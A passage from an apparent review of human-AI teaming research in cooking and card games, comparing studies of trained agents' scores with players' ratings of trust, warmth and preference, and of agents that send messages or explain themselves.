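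People commonly see AI teammates in that second way, according to research cited in *Out of sync* (2026), a study of student teams that worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. Researchers more often study performance and trust, the first and second most common topics in a review of 104 studies of people working with AI, *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026). Questionnaires for the cooking game rarely mention warmth, though Biswas and colleagues came close when they asked whether the partner had tried to work with the player.

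### What players thought of CoMeDi

Sarkar and colleagues had 25 people play with four agents. One was a plain self-play agent, and the other three had each learned from a group of eight simulated partners. They differed in how the researchers made those partners varied:

- ADAP's partners had to choose different actions in the same situations.
- XP's partners had to score badly with one another.
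- CoMeDi's partners also had to score badly with one another, but with a safeguard against sabotage.

The safeguard matters because sabotage is an easy way for a simulated partner to score badly with a stranger. The partner can start with a secret signal, such as putting a plate in an odd place, and stop cooperating if the other player doesn't respond. To prevent this, CoMeDi's partners also practised from positions that a mixture of partners had produced. They could then no longer be sure that a missing signal meant they were with a stranger, and sabotage could lower their score with a copy of themselves.

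Everyone played in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. In each kitchen they played two rounds alone, then two 40-second rounds with each agent in random order.

| Partner | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| XP | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 | Lower than CoMeDi and XP |

*Average soups per round, from Sarkar and colleagues.*

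CoMeDi scored significantly higher than the other three agents in both kitchens. Its lead over XP was much larger in the ring, where players have to agree on a direction.

After both rounds with an agent, players rated eight statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Quality |
|---|---|
| The AI followed my lead | Adaptiveness |
| It frequently blocked my progress | Obstruction |
| It was consistent | Predictability |
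| It always acted reasonably | Perceived competence |
| It was better than me at this game | Perceived competence |
| I trusted it to make good decisions | Trust |
| Its actions were human-like | Human-likeness |
| I would like to work with it again | Preference |

*Shortened wording.*

In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi had the best average rating on every statement. Players wanted to work with it again, but they also found it more skilled, trustworthy and human-like than the other partners, so the averages can't show which of these qualities made them want to work with it again. A halo effect could also have raised all eight ratings together.

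Sarkar and colleagues have published their anonymised data, which researchers could use to test whether, among rounds with the same score, trust predicts the wish to play again better than human-likeness does. With 25 players, four agents and two kitchens, there should be 200 completed questionnaires. The answer would be rough with so few players, but more informative than the averages.

### "Lazy" chefs and trusting ones

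The players' comments were more varied than the ratings. In the ring, one called CoMeDi "GODLIKE" and another wrote that they would hire it if they were a chef. A third wrote that CoMeDi sometimes broke the flow they had got into. Sarkar and colleagues explain that CoMeDi has no memory, so it can drop a convention that it and the player have settled on.

Players complained that ADAP and the self-play agent blocked them or did nothing. Opinions of XP were mixed. One player enjoyed the first round with XP, when both always went clockwise, but in the second found it too lazy to pick up an onion or a plate.

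In several comments, people attributed motives to the agents. In Cramped Room, one person wrote that the self-play agent "trusted me more than the others" because it waited for them to fetch the plate and deliver the soup, while the other agents rushed to do it themselves. Another person called XP lazy for similar behavior, holding a plate and waiting while they cooked. None of the eight rated statements was about intentions, so the ratings can't show how common such impressions were or whether they affected preferences.

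Another player thought CoMeDi could probably have earned the same score in Cramped Room by itself. This is high praise for its competence, but it could also be a complaint from a player who wants to feel useful.

### Was CoMeDi better than a person?

Eight other people played with all the agents and then, in person, with a human expert who had trained to adapt to different styles. CoMeDi's average was higher than the expert's in both kitchens, though the difference was barely significant in the ring (p = .045). Sarkar and colleagues conclude that CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance.

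That seems fair for the number of soups, though there was only one expert. The eight people had more practice by the time they met the expert, which should have helped the human's average. However, playing in person may also have made a difference, and eight is a small group.

The comparison doesn't show that players would rather cook with CoMeDi than with a person. Sarkar and colleagues report no questionnaire ratings of the expert, only that players called the expert "very good" and mentioned fast reflexes. Players might well trust the person more, as they did in Sheng and Paleja's teams of three.

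CoMeDi has since lost its lead among agents, because people scored more with CECP in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

### A Hanabi partner that scored well and annoyed people

Hanabi is a cooperative card game, not a cooking game. Players build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or spends a token on a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

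In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two agents. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer, while Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, with training designed to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Players didn't know which agent they were playing with.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = .71), but players clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, found it more reliable and thought it was the better Hanabi player. At least on average, then, players perceived a difference in competence that did not appear in the scores.

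Three players scored 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of the maximum, yet all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

| Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 68 | 54 | 6 |

*Totals over three games, from Siu and colleagues. The last row is the player with the highest combined total.*

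These four players all scored higher with Other-Play, but they didn't choose by score. One scored twice as much with it and still preferred the other partner. The four cases were selected, but unlike averages, they show how each player's scores relate to that player's own preference.

The comments suggest that people objected to particular moves. One player complained about giving the Other-Play agent information that "he just throws away". According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, one participant got a headache from the stress of the agent's bad play. Another thought the rule-based agent was dumb but workable.

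Players were split on which agent demanded more mental work. Their comments showed that Other-Play often demanded little because players had given up on working with it, so a low effort rating in the questionnaire is not necessarily a good sign.

Experienced players disliked Other-Play the most. The 19 self-described experts rated it much lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't help with a partner that plays in unfamiliar ways. Consistent with this, more experienced players scored higher with SmartBot, but experience was not significantly linked to score with Other-Play.

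### Scores with other programs are a poor guide

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) again used Hanabi, with eight agents and 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was practice. Players earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score.

After each set of games, players rated the teamwork, their trust in the agent, how predictable it was and how well they and the agent understood each other. The researchers added six of these ratings together and compared the total with various scores. They left out one agent that moved at random, because including it would have exaggerated the correlations.

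| Score | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| With the human player | 0.20 |
| With the agent's own copy | 0.17 |
| With agents trained by the same method | 0.23 |
| With other kinds of agent | 0.05 |

*From Siu and colleagues (2025).*

The score people achieved with an agent explained only about 4% of the variation in their ratings, and the agent's score with other kinds of agent explained almost none. Other-Play and a similar agent, Any-Play, scored highest with unfamiliar agents, averaging over 16 points, but players gave both low ratings.

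Siu and colleagues point out that agents' scores with partners trained by the same method predicted ratings better (0.23) than their scores with people did (0.20). That difference is too small to mean much, and the two figures cover different agents, since the 0.23 leaves out the rule-based ones. The correlations with scores from program partners are based on seven agents at most, however many people rated them, so a different selection of agents could easily change these correlations.

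The dislike in 2021 did not extend to all learned agents. Players gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that discourages secret codes. In its simplest version, the agent acts only on what the game reveals, without assuming that its partner's moves have a hidden meaning. People also scored higher with these agents than with Other-Play agents.

The larger study didn't fully repeat the 2021 result either, as SmartBot and Other-Play got similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues say this largely supports the earlier finding, but players in 2021 had clearly preferred SmartBot. The players' experience may explain the difference. About two thirds were experts in 2021, whereas in 2025 only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7. Novices in the earlier study had also rated the two agents similarly.

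### Moves that look stupid

In the 2025 study, players could press a button when their partner made a "questionable" move. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the agent had enough information to identify the card as unplayable. In 13% of those that followed a discard, it had enough information to identify the card as playable. These were clear mistakes, because the agent always had a better option.

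Agents that threw away playable cards more often also got lower ratings. Siu and colleagues estimate that an increase of one percentage point in such moves is associated with a drop of 9 points on a 35-point scale. But apart from the random agent, none made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so over the range that players encountered, the estimated drop is closer to 4 or 5 points. Other differences between the agents could account for some of it.

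Most presses after a discard, and over half of those after a played card, followed moves that were not mistakes of these two kinds. Some of these moves may have been other errors, and some may have been good moves that the player didn't understand, which can lower perceived competence just as much.

### How a human partner compares

In Hanabi, people rated a human partner as only slightly more cooperative than a rule-based agent. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games with another person, two with an agent whose rules came from human play, and two with a learned agent. On a six-point scale of how cooperative the partner seemed, the person averaged 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4.

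Players found out whether their partner was human after the games but before the questionnaire, which may explain part of the small gap in ratings between the person and the rule-based agent. The much larger gap between the rule-based agent and the learned agent is weak evidence about learned agents in general, because this one had learned by playing only with the rule-based agent.

Attig and colleagues also measured warmth and competence. Across the three partners, the correlation between how cooperative a partner seemed and how competent it seemed ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.43 to 0.59 for warmth. The correlation with competence is stronger partly because the cooperation scale includes items about reliability and good priorities, which are close to competence. The scale has no item on whether people want to play with the partner again.

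### Wanting a kind partner in Coins

The best evidence on that question comes from Coins, a game in which the players' interests conflict. Two players of different colours walk around a room collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

Suppose Maya is red and collects seven red coins, which gives her 7 points. If her partner takes two of them first, she gets 5 points for the rest and loses 4 for those two, leaving her with 1.

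In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) made four agents for this game. Two played only for their own points, and two also played for the other player's. One agent of each type played normally, while the other made a random move half the time. Players rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" each agent seemed. As the researchers had intended, the agents that also played for the other player's points seemed warmer, and the agents that played normally seemed more competent.

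In two experiments with about 100 people each, players played with all four agents and said which of their last two partners they preferred. The second experiment added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. In a third, 301 people played one round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
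|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | No significant effect |

*Change in the odds of preferring the partner, or of choosing to play with it again, for each extra point of warmth or competence. From McKee and colleagues.*

A value of 2.10 means that if half of the players would choose a given partner again, about 68% would choose a partner that seemed a point warmer. Their choice is a revealed preference because they then played with the partner they chose, or alone if they chose that.

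In all three experiments by McKee and colleagues, warmth and competence ratings together predicted players' preferences better than the players' own scores did. In the third, the ratings accounted for about 24% of the variation in choices, and the score accounted for about 10%. Both ratings still improved the predictions when the model also included the score.

In the first two experiments, players tended to prefer partners they found less competent. They even preferred the selfish agent that moved at random half the time to the selfish agent that played well. People may have called an agent warm simply because they liked it, but a general liking can't easily explain why they found the partners they preferred less competent.

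McKee and colleagues didn't expect this and don't settle on a reason. One possibility is that a clumsy partner takes fewer of the player's coins and leaves more of its own uncollected. "I stole some of their coins because it was easy," one participant wrote, and felt "kind of bad" about it. Another was so angry at a selfish agent that they wanted to download its code and erase it.

### What carries over to the kitchen

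Competence should normally count in an agent's favour in Overcooked, because every soup earns both players the same number of points and the agent can't get ahead at the player's expense. In Coins, a skilled selfish partner takes points from the player. Coins players can also use a partner's warmth to predict whether it will leave their coins alone, which affects their future score. Warmth may matter less in Overcooked, where players can only judge it from how the agent treats them, such as whether it steps aside or waits for them to deliver the soup.

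Hanabi is closer to Overcooked because the players share a score, but it gives them more reason to resent a bad partner. They can't see their own cards, so they have to trust the other player's hints. They take turns, which leaves time to think about every odd move. A discarded 5 can't be replaced, because there is only one in each colour. The sessions in 2021 also lasted about two hours.

A gap between the team's score and how much players like the agent as large as the one in Siu and colleagues' 2021 Hanabi study seems less likely in a one-minute round of Overcooked. Players can see the whole kitchen, and a wasted step takes a fraction of a second. In four of the five standard kitchens, they can also give up on the agent and make soup alone. Siu and colleagues warn against generalising from Hanabi.

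Players' dislike of moves that make no sense probably does carry over. One player in the CoMeDi study complained that ADAP blocked them from collecting the soup by standing at a full pot with an onion, apparently trying to put it in. Researchers could count such moves automatically and check whether they lower trust more than other delays of the same length. If they do, an agent could gain trust by avoiding a few obvious blunders, even if its score hardly changed.

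The choice from the Coins study would also work in a cooking game. After a few rounds in Counter Circuit, players could rate the agent's warmth, competence, trustworthiness and human-likeness, then choose whether to cook the next round with it or alone, for the same pay. Researchers could then see which rating best predicted the choice among players who had made the same number of soups.

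## Partners that send messages or explain themselves

Most of the agents described so far communicate only through their moves. Researchers have also built partners that write or speak, often using a language model. It's hard to say whether the words alone change how people feel about a partner, because an agent that talks usually plays differently too. In the two studies that changed only the messages, they had no clear effect on the score. Written messages may have made people trust the partner slightly more, while spoken ones seem to have weakened players' bond with it.

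### Four kinds of message

Suppose Maya and an agent are making soup in Counter Circuit. The agent could send her four kinds of message:

- An announcement, such as "I'm getting an onion", tells her what the agent is about to do.
- An instruction, such as "Put your onion on the counter", tells her what to do.
- An answer, such as "OK, I'll fetch the dish", responds to something she has said.
- An explanation, such as "I left the pot because you had the last onion", gives the reason for something the agent has already done.

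When an AI partner announces what it will do next, the message helps only if it's true and the player still has time to change plans. An instruction saves the player some planning, but they may not like being told what to do. An explanation comes too late to help with the move it describes, though it may help the player predict the partner's next one.

Researchers often call an agent's announcements "explanations". In both studies that changed only the messages, the agent said or showed what it was doing next, so neither tested whether players want a partner to explain its past actions.

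Messages can also go from the player to the agent. *Two Many Cooks* (Rosero, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) describes an early plan for a study in which about 102 experienced Overcooked 2 players would give their partner spoken commands, and the partner could reply only with emoticons. Some players would believe their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a person would secretly control it every time. The researchers planned to count how many commands the partner accepted and carried out. The paper has no results, and the study would test how people talk to a supposed AI, not whether they like an AI that talks to them.

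### The cost of a message

Reading an agent's messages takes attention away from the kitchen. If the agent sends a message every six seconds and each takes a second to read, the player spends about a sixth of the round reading. Spoken messages let players keep their eyes on the game but are harder to ignore.

Sending messages can be even more of a burden. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people control a chef with the keyboard and click buttons with the mouse to send ready-made messages, such as a request for bread. Most players who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. They said that sending them was extra work and hurt their play. Most players who could receive messages said the messages were hard to pay attention to and that they watched what the agent did instead.

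People don't necessarily talk much to each other either. In *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* (Schröder, Heinrich and Kopp, 2025), 15 pairs of people played a similar cooking game with headsets that let them talk as much as they liked, but they coordinated with very little explicit communication.

An agent has to choose its messages carefully. *CollabBench* (2026) uses a language model to judge Overcooked partners and penalizes them for both unnecessary messages and missed chances to communicate. But the language model doesn't have to cook while reading the messages, as players do, so its judgments can't replace players' own opinions.

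### An agent that announces its next job

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, added messages to a version of HA2. HA2 chooses a subtask and then makes the moves to carry it out, and the messages came directly from that choice. If it chose "serve soup", for example, it could say "Now I'll serve soup."

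In a pilot test, people found a constant stream of these messages overwhelming, so the researchers limited the agent to one message every six seconds. It sent messages mainly when the player was in its way, or when it began an important step, had walked a long way or changed subtasks.

Thirty-eight people each played four 80-second rounds in Counter Circuit with the same trained agent. One group received no messages, another saw messages at the bottom of the screen, and a third heard a computer voice read the messages out.

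| | No messages | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

*From Fernandes and Sardinha.*

The groups with messages scored about half a soup less per round than the group without, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .14). They improved faster, though this difference was not significant either (p = .09). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that messages may help people get used to an agent.

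However, the players with messages may have improved faster only because they started further behind. A straight line through each group's scores rises from about 118 to 132 points without messages, and from about 100 to 128 with them. Perhaps the messages distracted players at first, or that group had more players who started slowly.

Ratings of likeability, perceived intelligence and fluency did not differ significantly between the groups. The study could have missed fairly large differences because it had so few players and used a strict correction for comparing 13 ratings.

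The groups clearly differed only in the players' bond with the agent, which the researchers measured with items adapted from a questionnaire about counsellors and their clients. Players who heard the messages reported a weaker bond than players who read them (p = .017) or received none (p < .001). The last two groups did not differ significantly.

Fernandes and Sardinha think that a voice makes the agent sound like a teammate who will do what it says, which this agent often didn't. It chose a new subtask at every time step, so it could announce one job and start another a moment later. One player in the text group noticed this. Someone who had played with the silent agent wrote, "I think we became friends," while a player in the voice group had hoped to become "more synchronized" with the agent but felt that it got in the way more with each round.

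This explanation is plausible, but the text group received the same unreliable announcements and didn't report a significantly weaker bond. Some of them hardly noticed the messages. One saw them only in the last round because they had been "very visually focused on the middle of the screen". The computer voice may also have been annoying in itself, and its quality depended on the player's browser. The researchers also excluded three people, all of whom seem to have come from the voice group, which is a lot for a group that ended up with only ten.

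One player suggested that the agent should say "Get out the way" instead of announcing that it was trying to serve a plate. Another complained that they couldn't tell the agent to do something different. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a cooking game in which the screen shows the assistant's next action and the player can give it instructions.

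### Does showing intentions build trust?

In an earlier study, players rated a partner better when they could see its intentions. In *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023), 60 people played 50 rounds of 50 seconds each with a simple planning agent adapted from the 2019 project. Half of the players saw the agent's intentions on the screen at three levels: its overall goal, next step and immediate movement.

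Showing players the agent's intentions did not significantly change the score (p = .37). At the end, players who had seen the intentions rated the agent's contribution higher (p = .019) and trusted it more (p = .028). They also tended to find the teamwork more fluent (p = .056), but their working relationship with the agent did not differ significantly.

These p-values match a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the expected direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give about .04 for contribution, .06 for trust and .11 for fluency. The effects are also modest. If one player were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the intentions would rate contribution higher about 66% of the time, counting ties as half.

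Players' ratings of the agent's contribution differed more between the groups than its actual share of the useful work did. The display may have led players to notice and credit work that players without it overlooked, so the extra credit wasn't necessarily a mistake. But players who credited the agent with more also tended to have lower scores, so greater trust in this agent wasn't clearly good.

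Players who saw the intentions pressed fewer keys but made about as many "interact" moves. Le Guillou and colleagues interpret this as more efficient play. But the players' scores weren't any higher, and they may have moved less because they were busy reading.

The experiment didn't compare communication with performance, despite the paper's subtitle, "Communication Trumps Performance". That comparison would have required a better-performing agent that didn't show its intentions. The result is closer to McDonald and Gonzalez's finding that displaying a partner's settings made the partner more predictable but hardly more enjoyable.

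The two studies of announcements don't contradict each other much, since neither found that written information changed the working relationship. Fernandes and Sardinha found no effect on trust, but their trust scale had only two items, and answers to them were poorly correlated. Their players also played for less than six minutes, while Le Guillou's had about an hour to learn what the display meant.

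### Messages in both directions

Zhang and colleagues tested announcements and players' messages together. In their study, 68 people made burgers with a language-model partner in a kitchen based on Counter Circuit. Each person played three games with a version that tried to infer the player's intentions and three with a version that didn't. The agent decided when to send messages, which were at most ten words long.

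| Who could send messages | Players | Best score | We worked fluently | I understand the agent | The agent understands me |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 179 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 169 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Only the player | 17 | 172 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Both | 16 | 164 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

*Averages over both versions of the agent, with ratings from 1 to 5 and shortened wording. Calculated from Zhang and colleagues.*

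The group without messages scored highest and the group with messages in both directions scored lowest. The gap was 15 points, less than the value of one beef burger. Zhang and colleagues report that communication had a significant effect on the score and suggest that the messages distracted people.

However, the agent could change its plan in response to a player's message, so its play may also have differed in the groups where players could write. The fairest comparison is between the silent group and the group where only the agent could write, using the version of the agent that didn't try to infer intentions. Players averaged 177 points with the silent agent and 169 with the one that sent messages. The standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Players also rated the silent agent slightly higher for fluency, at 3.8 compared with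 3.6, but that difference is well within chance too.

Players gave the best ratings for fluency and for understanding the agent when they could send messages but the agent couldn't. Most of them hardly sent any, so the messages probably weren't the reason. They may have liked having the option, or that group may have been more generous with its ratings. Zhang and colleagues report no significance test for these differences.

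Some players said the agent's messages helped them avoid doing a job it had already taken on. Others, like players of the HA2 version, complained that its words and actions didn't match.

### How much talking do players want?

Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared four language-model partners:

- The inactive partner never communicated.
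- The passive partner responded only when the player asked for something.
- The active partner also suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds.
- The superactive partner gave the player instructions for every subtask.

Sixteen people played one 60-second round with each partner in an easy, a medium and a hard kitchen. The harder kitchens had more dead ends, and the hardest also had recipes with both onions and tomatoes.

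In the easy kitchen, players scored highest with the passive partner, averaging 84 points, with each correct soup worth 53. They scored lowest with the inactive partner, yet more than half preferred it. In one of the harder kitchens, they scored nearly twice as much with the superactive partner as with the passive one, but nine of the 16 players (56%) chose the passive partner and nobody chose the superactive one. If everyone had chosen at random, one of the four partners would have received nine or more votes only about 3% of the time.

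In the hard kitchen, the active partner scored highest, followed by the superactive partner and then the two quieter ones. Players were more willing to accept frequent help as the kitchens got harder. But some found the advice poor, and one wrote that the agent was "not as smart as me".

Players rated a partner as more intelligent and trustworthy the more it communicated, so the superactive partner scored highest on both. Its ratings also varied the most from person to person. Nobody chose it in one of the kitchens, but a researcher who had asked only about trust and intelligence might still have recommended it.

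These results don't show what players thought of the messages alone, because conversations also changed how the agent played. If a player said she wanted to fetch the onions, the agent could take that job off its own list. The passive partner may have scored well in the easy kitchen because it did what people asked. The game also paused while the player and the agent discussed strategy, so talking didn't use up playing time. Players might have liked frequent advice less if the clock had kept running.

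Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent should talk more when the task is too hard for the player but not for the agent. That seems sensible, but they didn't test an agent that does this, and three kitchens and 16 players are a small basis for a general rule.

### Partners that follow spoken commands

Language models are slow for a game in which people make about three moves a second. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore used a large model to interpret commands and talk to the player, a smaller one to choose jobs and a simple program to make the moves. Their agent, HLA, can respond to "Chop 3 tomatoes" and then understand that "one more" means another chopped tomato. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) and *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent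 Framework* (2025) also draw on psychology's distinction between fast and slow thinking.

People scored about 50% more with HLA than with the agents it was compared with, and liked it best. But each of those agents lacked one of HLA's three parts, and HLA also acted faster and understood commands better. People may have liked it because it promptly did what they asked, regardless of what it said in reply.

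Results from a simulated household task have the same limitation. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), people trusted an agent more when it sent well-timed messages than when it sent none, while unnecessary messages made the work less efficient. The messages told people what the agent was doing, but they also improved its own work by getting it information that saved unnecessary trips.

### Testing the words alone

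Two small changes to the HA2 study could help explain why players felt less of a bond with the speaking agent. In one version, the agent would play exactly as before but announce a subtask only after pursuing it for a second, so it would less often announce a subtask and then drop it. In another, the same voice would read out the remaining time instead of the agent's intentions. If the bond were just as weak with the time announcements, the voice would be the likely problem. If the bond recovered only with the delayed announcements, players would probably be reacting to the agent not doing what it had announced.

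Researchers also need to ask which version of an agent people prefer. In the three studies that come closest to isolating the effect of messages, each player either always had the agent's messages or never did, so nobody could choose between the same agent with and without them. A new study could let players try HA2 with text, with a voice and in silence, and then choose one version for the next ten rounds. The players in the HA2 study were mostly experienced gamers, and a beginner might find announcements useful for the first few rounds and tiresome after that. Adding a mute button and recording when people pressed it would show how long they found the messages worth their attention.

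## Whether training on team reward produces partners people want

Researchers usually train an agent to earn as many shared points as possible and only afterwards find out whether people like it. The case for doing this rests on three claims:

- The shared score captures what the team is for.
- An agent that maximises the score with simulated partners will also do well with people.
- People prefer the partners they do well with.

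If all three are true, developers can train on points alone and expect a partner people want. In training, the agent's behaviour changes so as to increase

*J* = average over simulated partners of (*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …)

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the points the pair earns at successive time steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. With γ = 0.99, a 20-point soup delivered after 100 steps counts for about 7.3 points, so the agent gains by delivering soups sooner. The expression in brackets is the objective that Biswas and colleagues give for a game with a shared score. It doesn't depend on who delivered the soup or who had to step aside, unless that changes the points.

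### Is the score what players care about?

Players may want more than a high score, even though the game's designers decide what earns points and so, in one sense, define the team's purpose. They may also want an easy time, some influence over how the pair works and a part in the cooking. McDonald and Gonzalez found that players enjoyed a partner more when they could adjust its habits. Yu and colleagues' early testers felt uncomfortable with an agent so fast that it left them little to do.

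Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with an example in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*. A player and an agent stand on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move. The agent can either push the obstacle towards the player, walk through and take a coin, or pull the obstacle back and let the player take the coin. The team gets the coin either way, so a reward for the coin is the same for both choices.

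They also asked 30 experienced players of Honor of Kings, a battle game between two teams of five, what they wanted from a match. A high MVP score, which rates a player's own performance, got more votes than winning. Overcooked players, who normally see only the shared score, may care less about personal achievement.

### Does practice with programs prepare an agent for people?

Better practice partners can certainly help. GOAT, one of the agents from the Burrito study, practises with the generated partners that have the most "regret":

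regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the agent

GOAT's training favours partners with high regret, which is the partner's score with its own copy minus its score with the agent. A partner that earns 100 points with its own copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60. A partner that stands in a corner all round earns nothing with its own copy, so its regret is never above 0 and GOAT's training does not favour it. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested GOAT with 40 people. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, it scored 38% more than the best earlier agent. In Counter Circuit, its score was not significantly different from GAMMA's.

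Tests with programs as partners can weed out poor agents, but they can't replace tests with people, because agents only sometimes rank the same in both. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, PIP scored highest with unfamiliar programs in all four kitchens, and GOAT beat GAMMA in three of them. The order with people was also PIP, GOAT, GAMMA, though the last two were close. But in the CooT study, HSP scored highest with programs and lowest with people.

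### Why agents learn to cook alone

Training can also miss the best way of working together. Suppose two agents are learning to play in Counter Circuit. Each can try passing onions across the left end of the counter, passing them across the right end, or carrying them around it alone.

| | Partner passes at the left | Partner passes at the right | Partner carries alone | Average with a random partner |
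|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes at the left | 100 | 0 | 60 | 53 |
| Agent passes at the right | 0 | 100 | 60 | 53 |
| Agent carries alone | 60 | 60 | 80 | 67 |

*Invented points per round.*

Passing scores highest, at 100, but only if both agents do it at the same end. While the agents still choose at random, carrying scores higher on average, so training makes carrying more likely. Once both carry, the score falls from 80 to 60 if one agent tries passing, and neither can reach 100 by changing alone.

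The plan worth 100 points is a shadowed equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls an equilibrium shadowed if changing strategy alone can leave a player with a lower score than it ever could at some other equilibrium. An agent that switches from the left end to the right can end up with 0 points, whereas an agent that stops carrying never gets less than 60. The table follows the pattern of an example in the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where a safe choice shadows two equally good joint plans.

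*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how confident a learner must be in its partner in a game with three actions. A pair earns 3 points if both choose the risky action, but there is a 6-point penalty if only one does. The risky action is worth choosing only if the partner chooses it more than two fifths of the time. A partner choosing at random picks it only a third of the time, so both learners drift away from the best plan. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) adds that the better plan looks even worse once the pair has settled on the other one. In the invented kitchen, passing trails carrying by 13 points at first and by 20 once the partner always carries.

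Biswas and colleagues think shadowed equilibria explain why agents so often ignored the onions that people left on the counter. Some of their results fit this explanation. In Counter Circuit, for example, two copies of FCP scored 60 points without a single handover that contributed to a delivered soup (a "constructive interdependence"). But two copies of COLE did learn to pass onions there, so training doesn't always get stuck. A direct test of the explanation would record how often agents try passing early in training and whether they later stop.

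Training with varied partners doesn't necessarily solve this. If only one simulated partner in ten uses the left end of the counter and the rest carry, the agent's best choice with that group is to carry. With the points in the table, passing at the left scores more than carrying only if more than a third of the partners use that end. A person who would gladly take the onions then meets an agent that has learned not to offer any, because that was the best choice with its practice partners.

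### Do people prefer the partners they do well with?

They usually do when one partner scores far more than the other, but there are exceptions:

- Players rated CEC above E3T even though they scored more with E3T.
- Strouse's players preferred BCP to PP, although both delivered about the same amount of soup.
- The imitation agent in the CooT study scored almost as much as MEP but got much worse ratings.
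- In one kitchen, nobody chose the language-model partner that gave constant instructions, although players scored nearly twice as much with it as with the partner they chose most.
- In the larger Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, people's scores explained only about 4% of the variation in their ratings.

The strongest evidence against the claim that training on team reward produces partners people want comes from the cases of CEC and the partner that gave constant instructions. In both cases, players liked the higher-scoring partner less. Each result comes from a single study.

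### In defence of the score

Researchers can train agents on points without needing people to play or give ratings. McDonald and Gonzalez trained their agents for 500 million time steps. At the usual speed of about 400 steps a minute, a person would have to play nonstop for almost two and a half years to match that. Siu and colleagues consider direct human feedback almost never practical in this kind of training. Points are also hard to dispute because a soup either reaches the serving counter or doesn't, while a rating can depend on the wording of the question and on which partner the person played with before.

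Training methods that raise team scores have often raised players' ratings too. PIP, CECP and SBC all beat their rivals on both score and ratings. TALENTS scored more than the best response agent, and players also found it more fluent and trustworthy. However, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), which describes the same TALENTS study, reports that players could earn a bonus of up to $3 for performance, so they had a reason to like a high-scoring partner.

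Training on points can also make an agent more pleasant as a side effect, by discouraging habits that waste time, such as blocking the pot. It doesn't discourage habits that inconvenience the player without lowering the team's score, such as always making the player step aside.

### A bonus for working together

Biswas and colleagues tried adding their measure of cooperation to the reward:

new reward = task reward + 0.3 × reward for constructive interdependence

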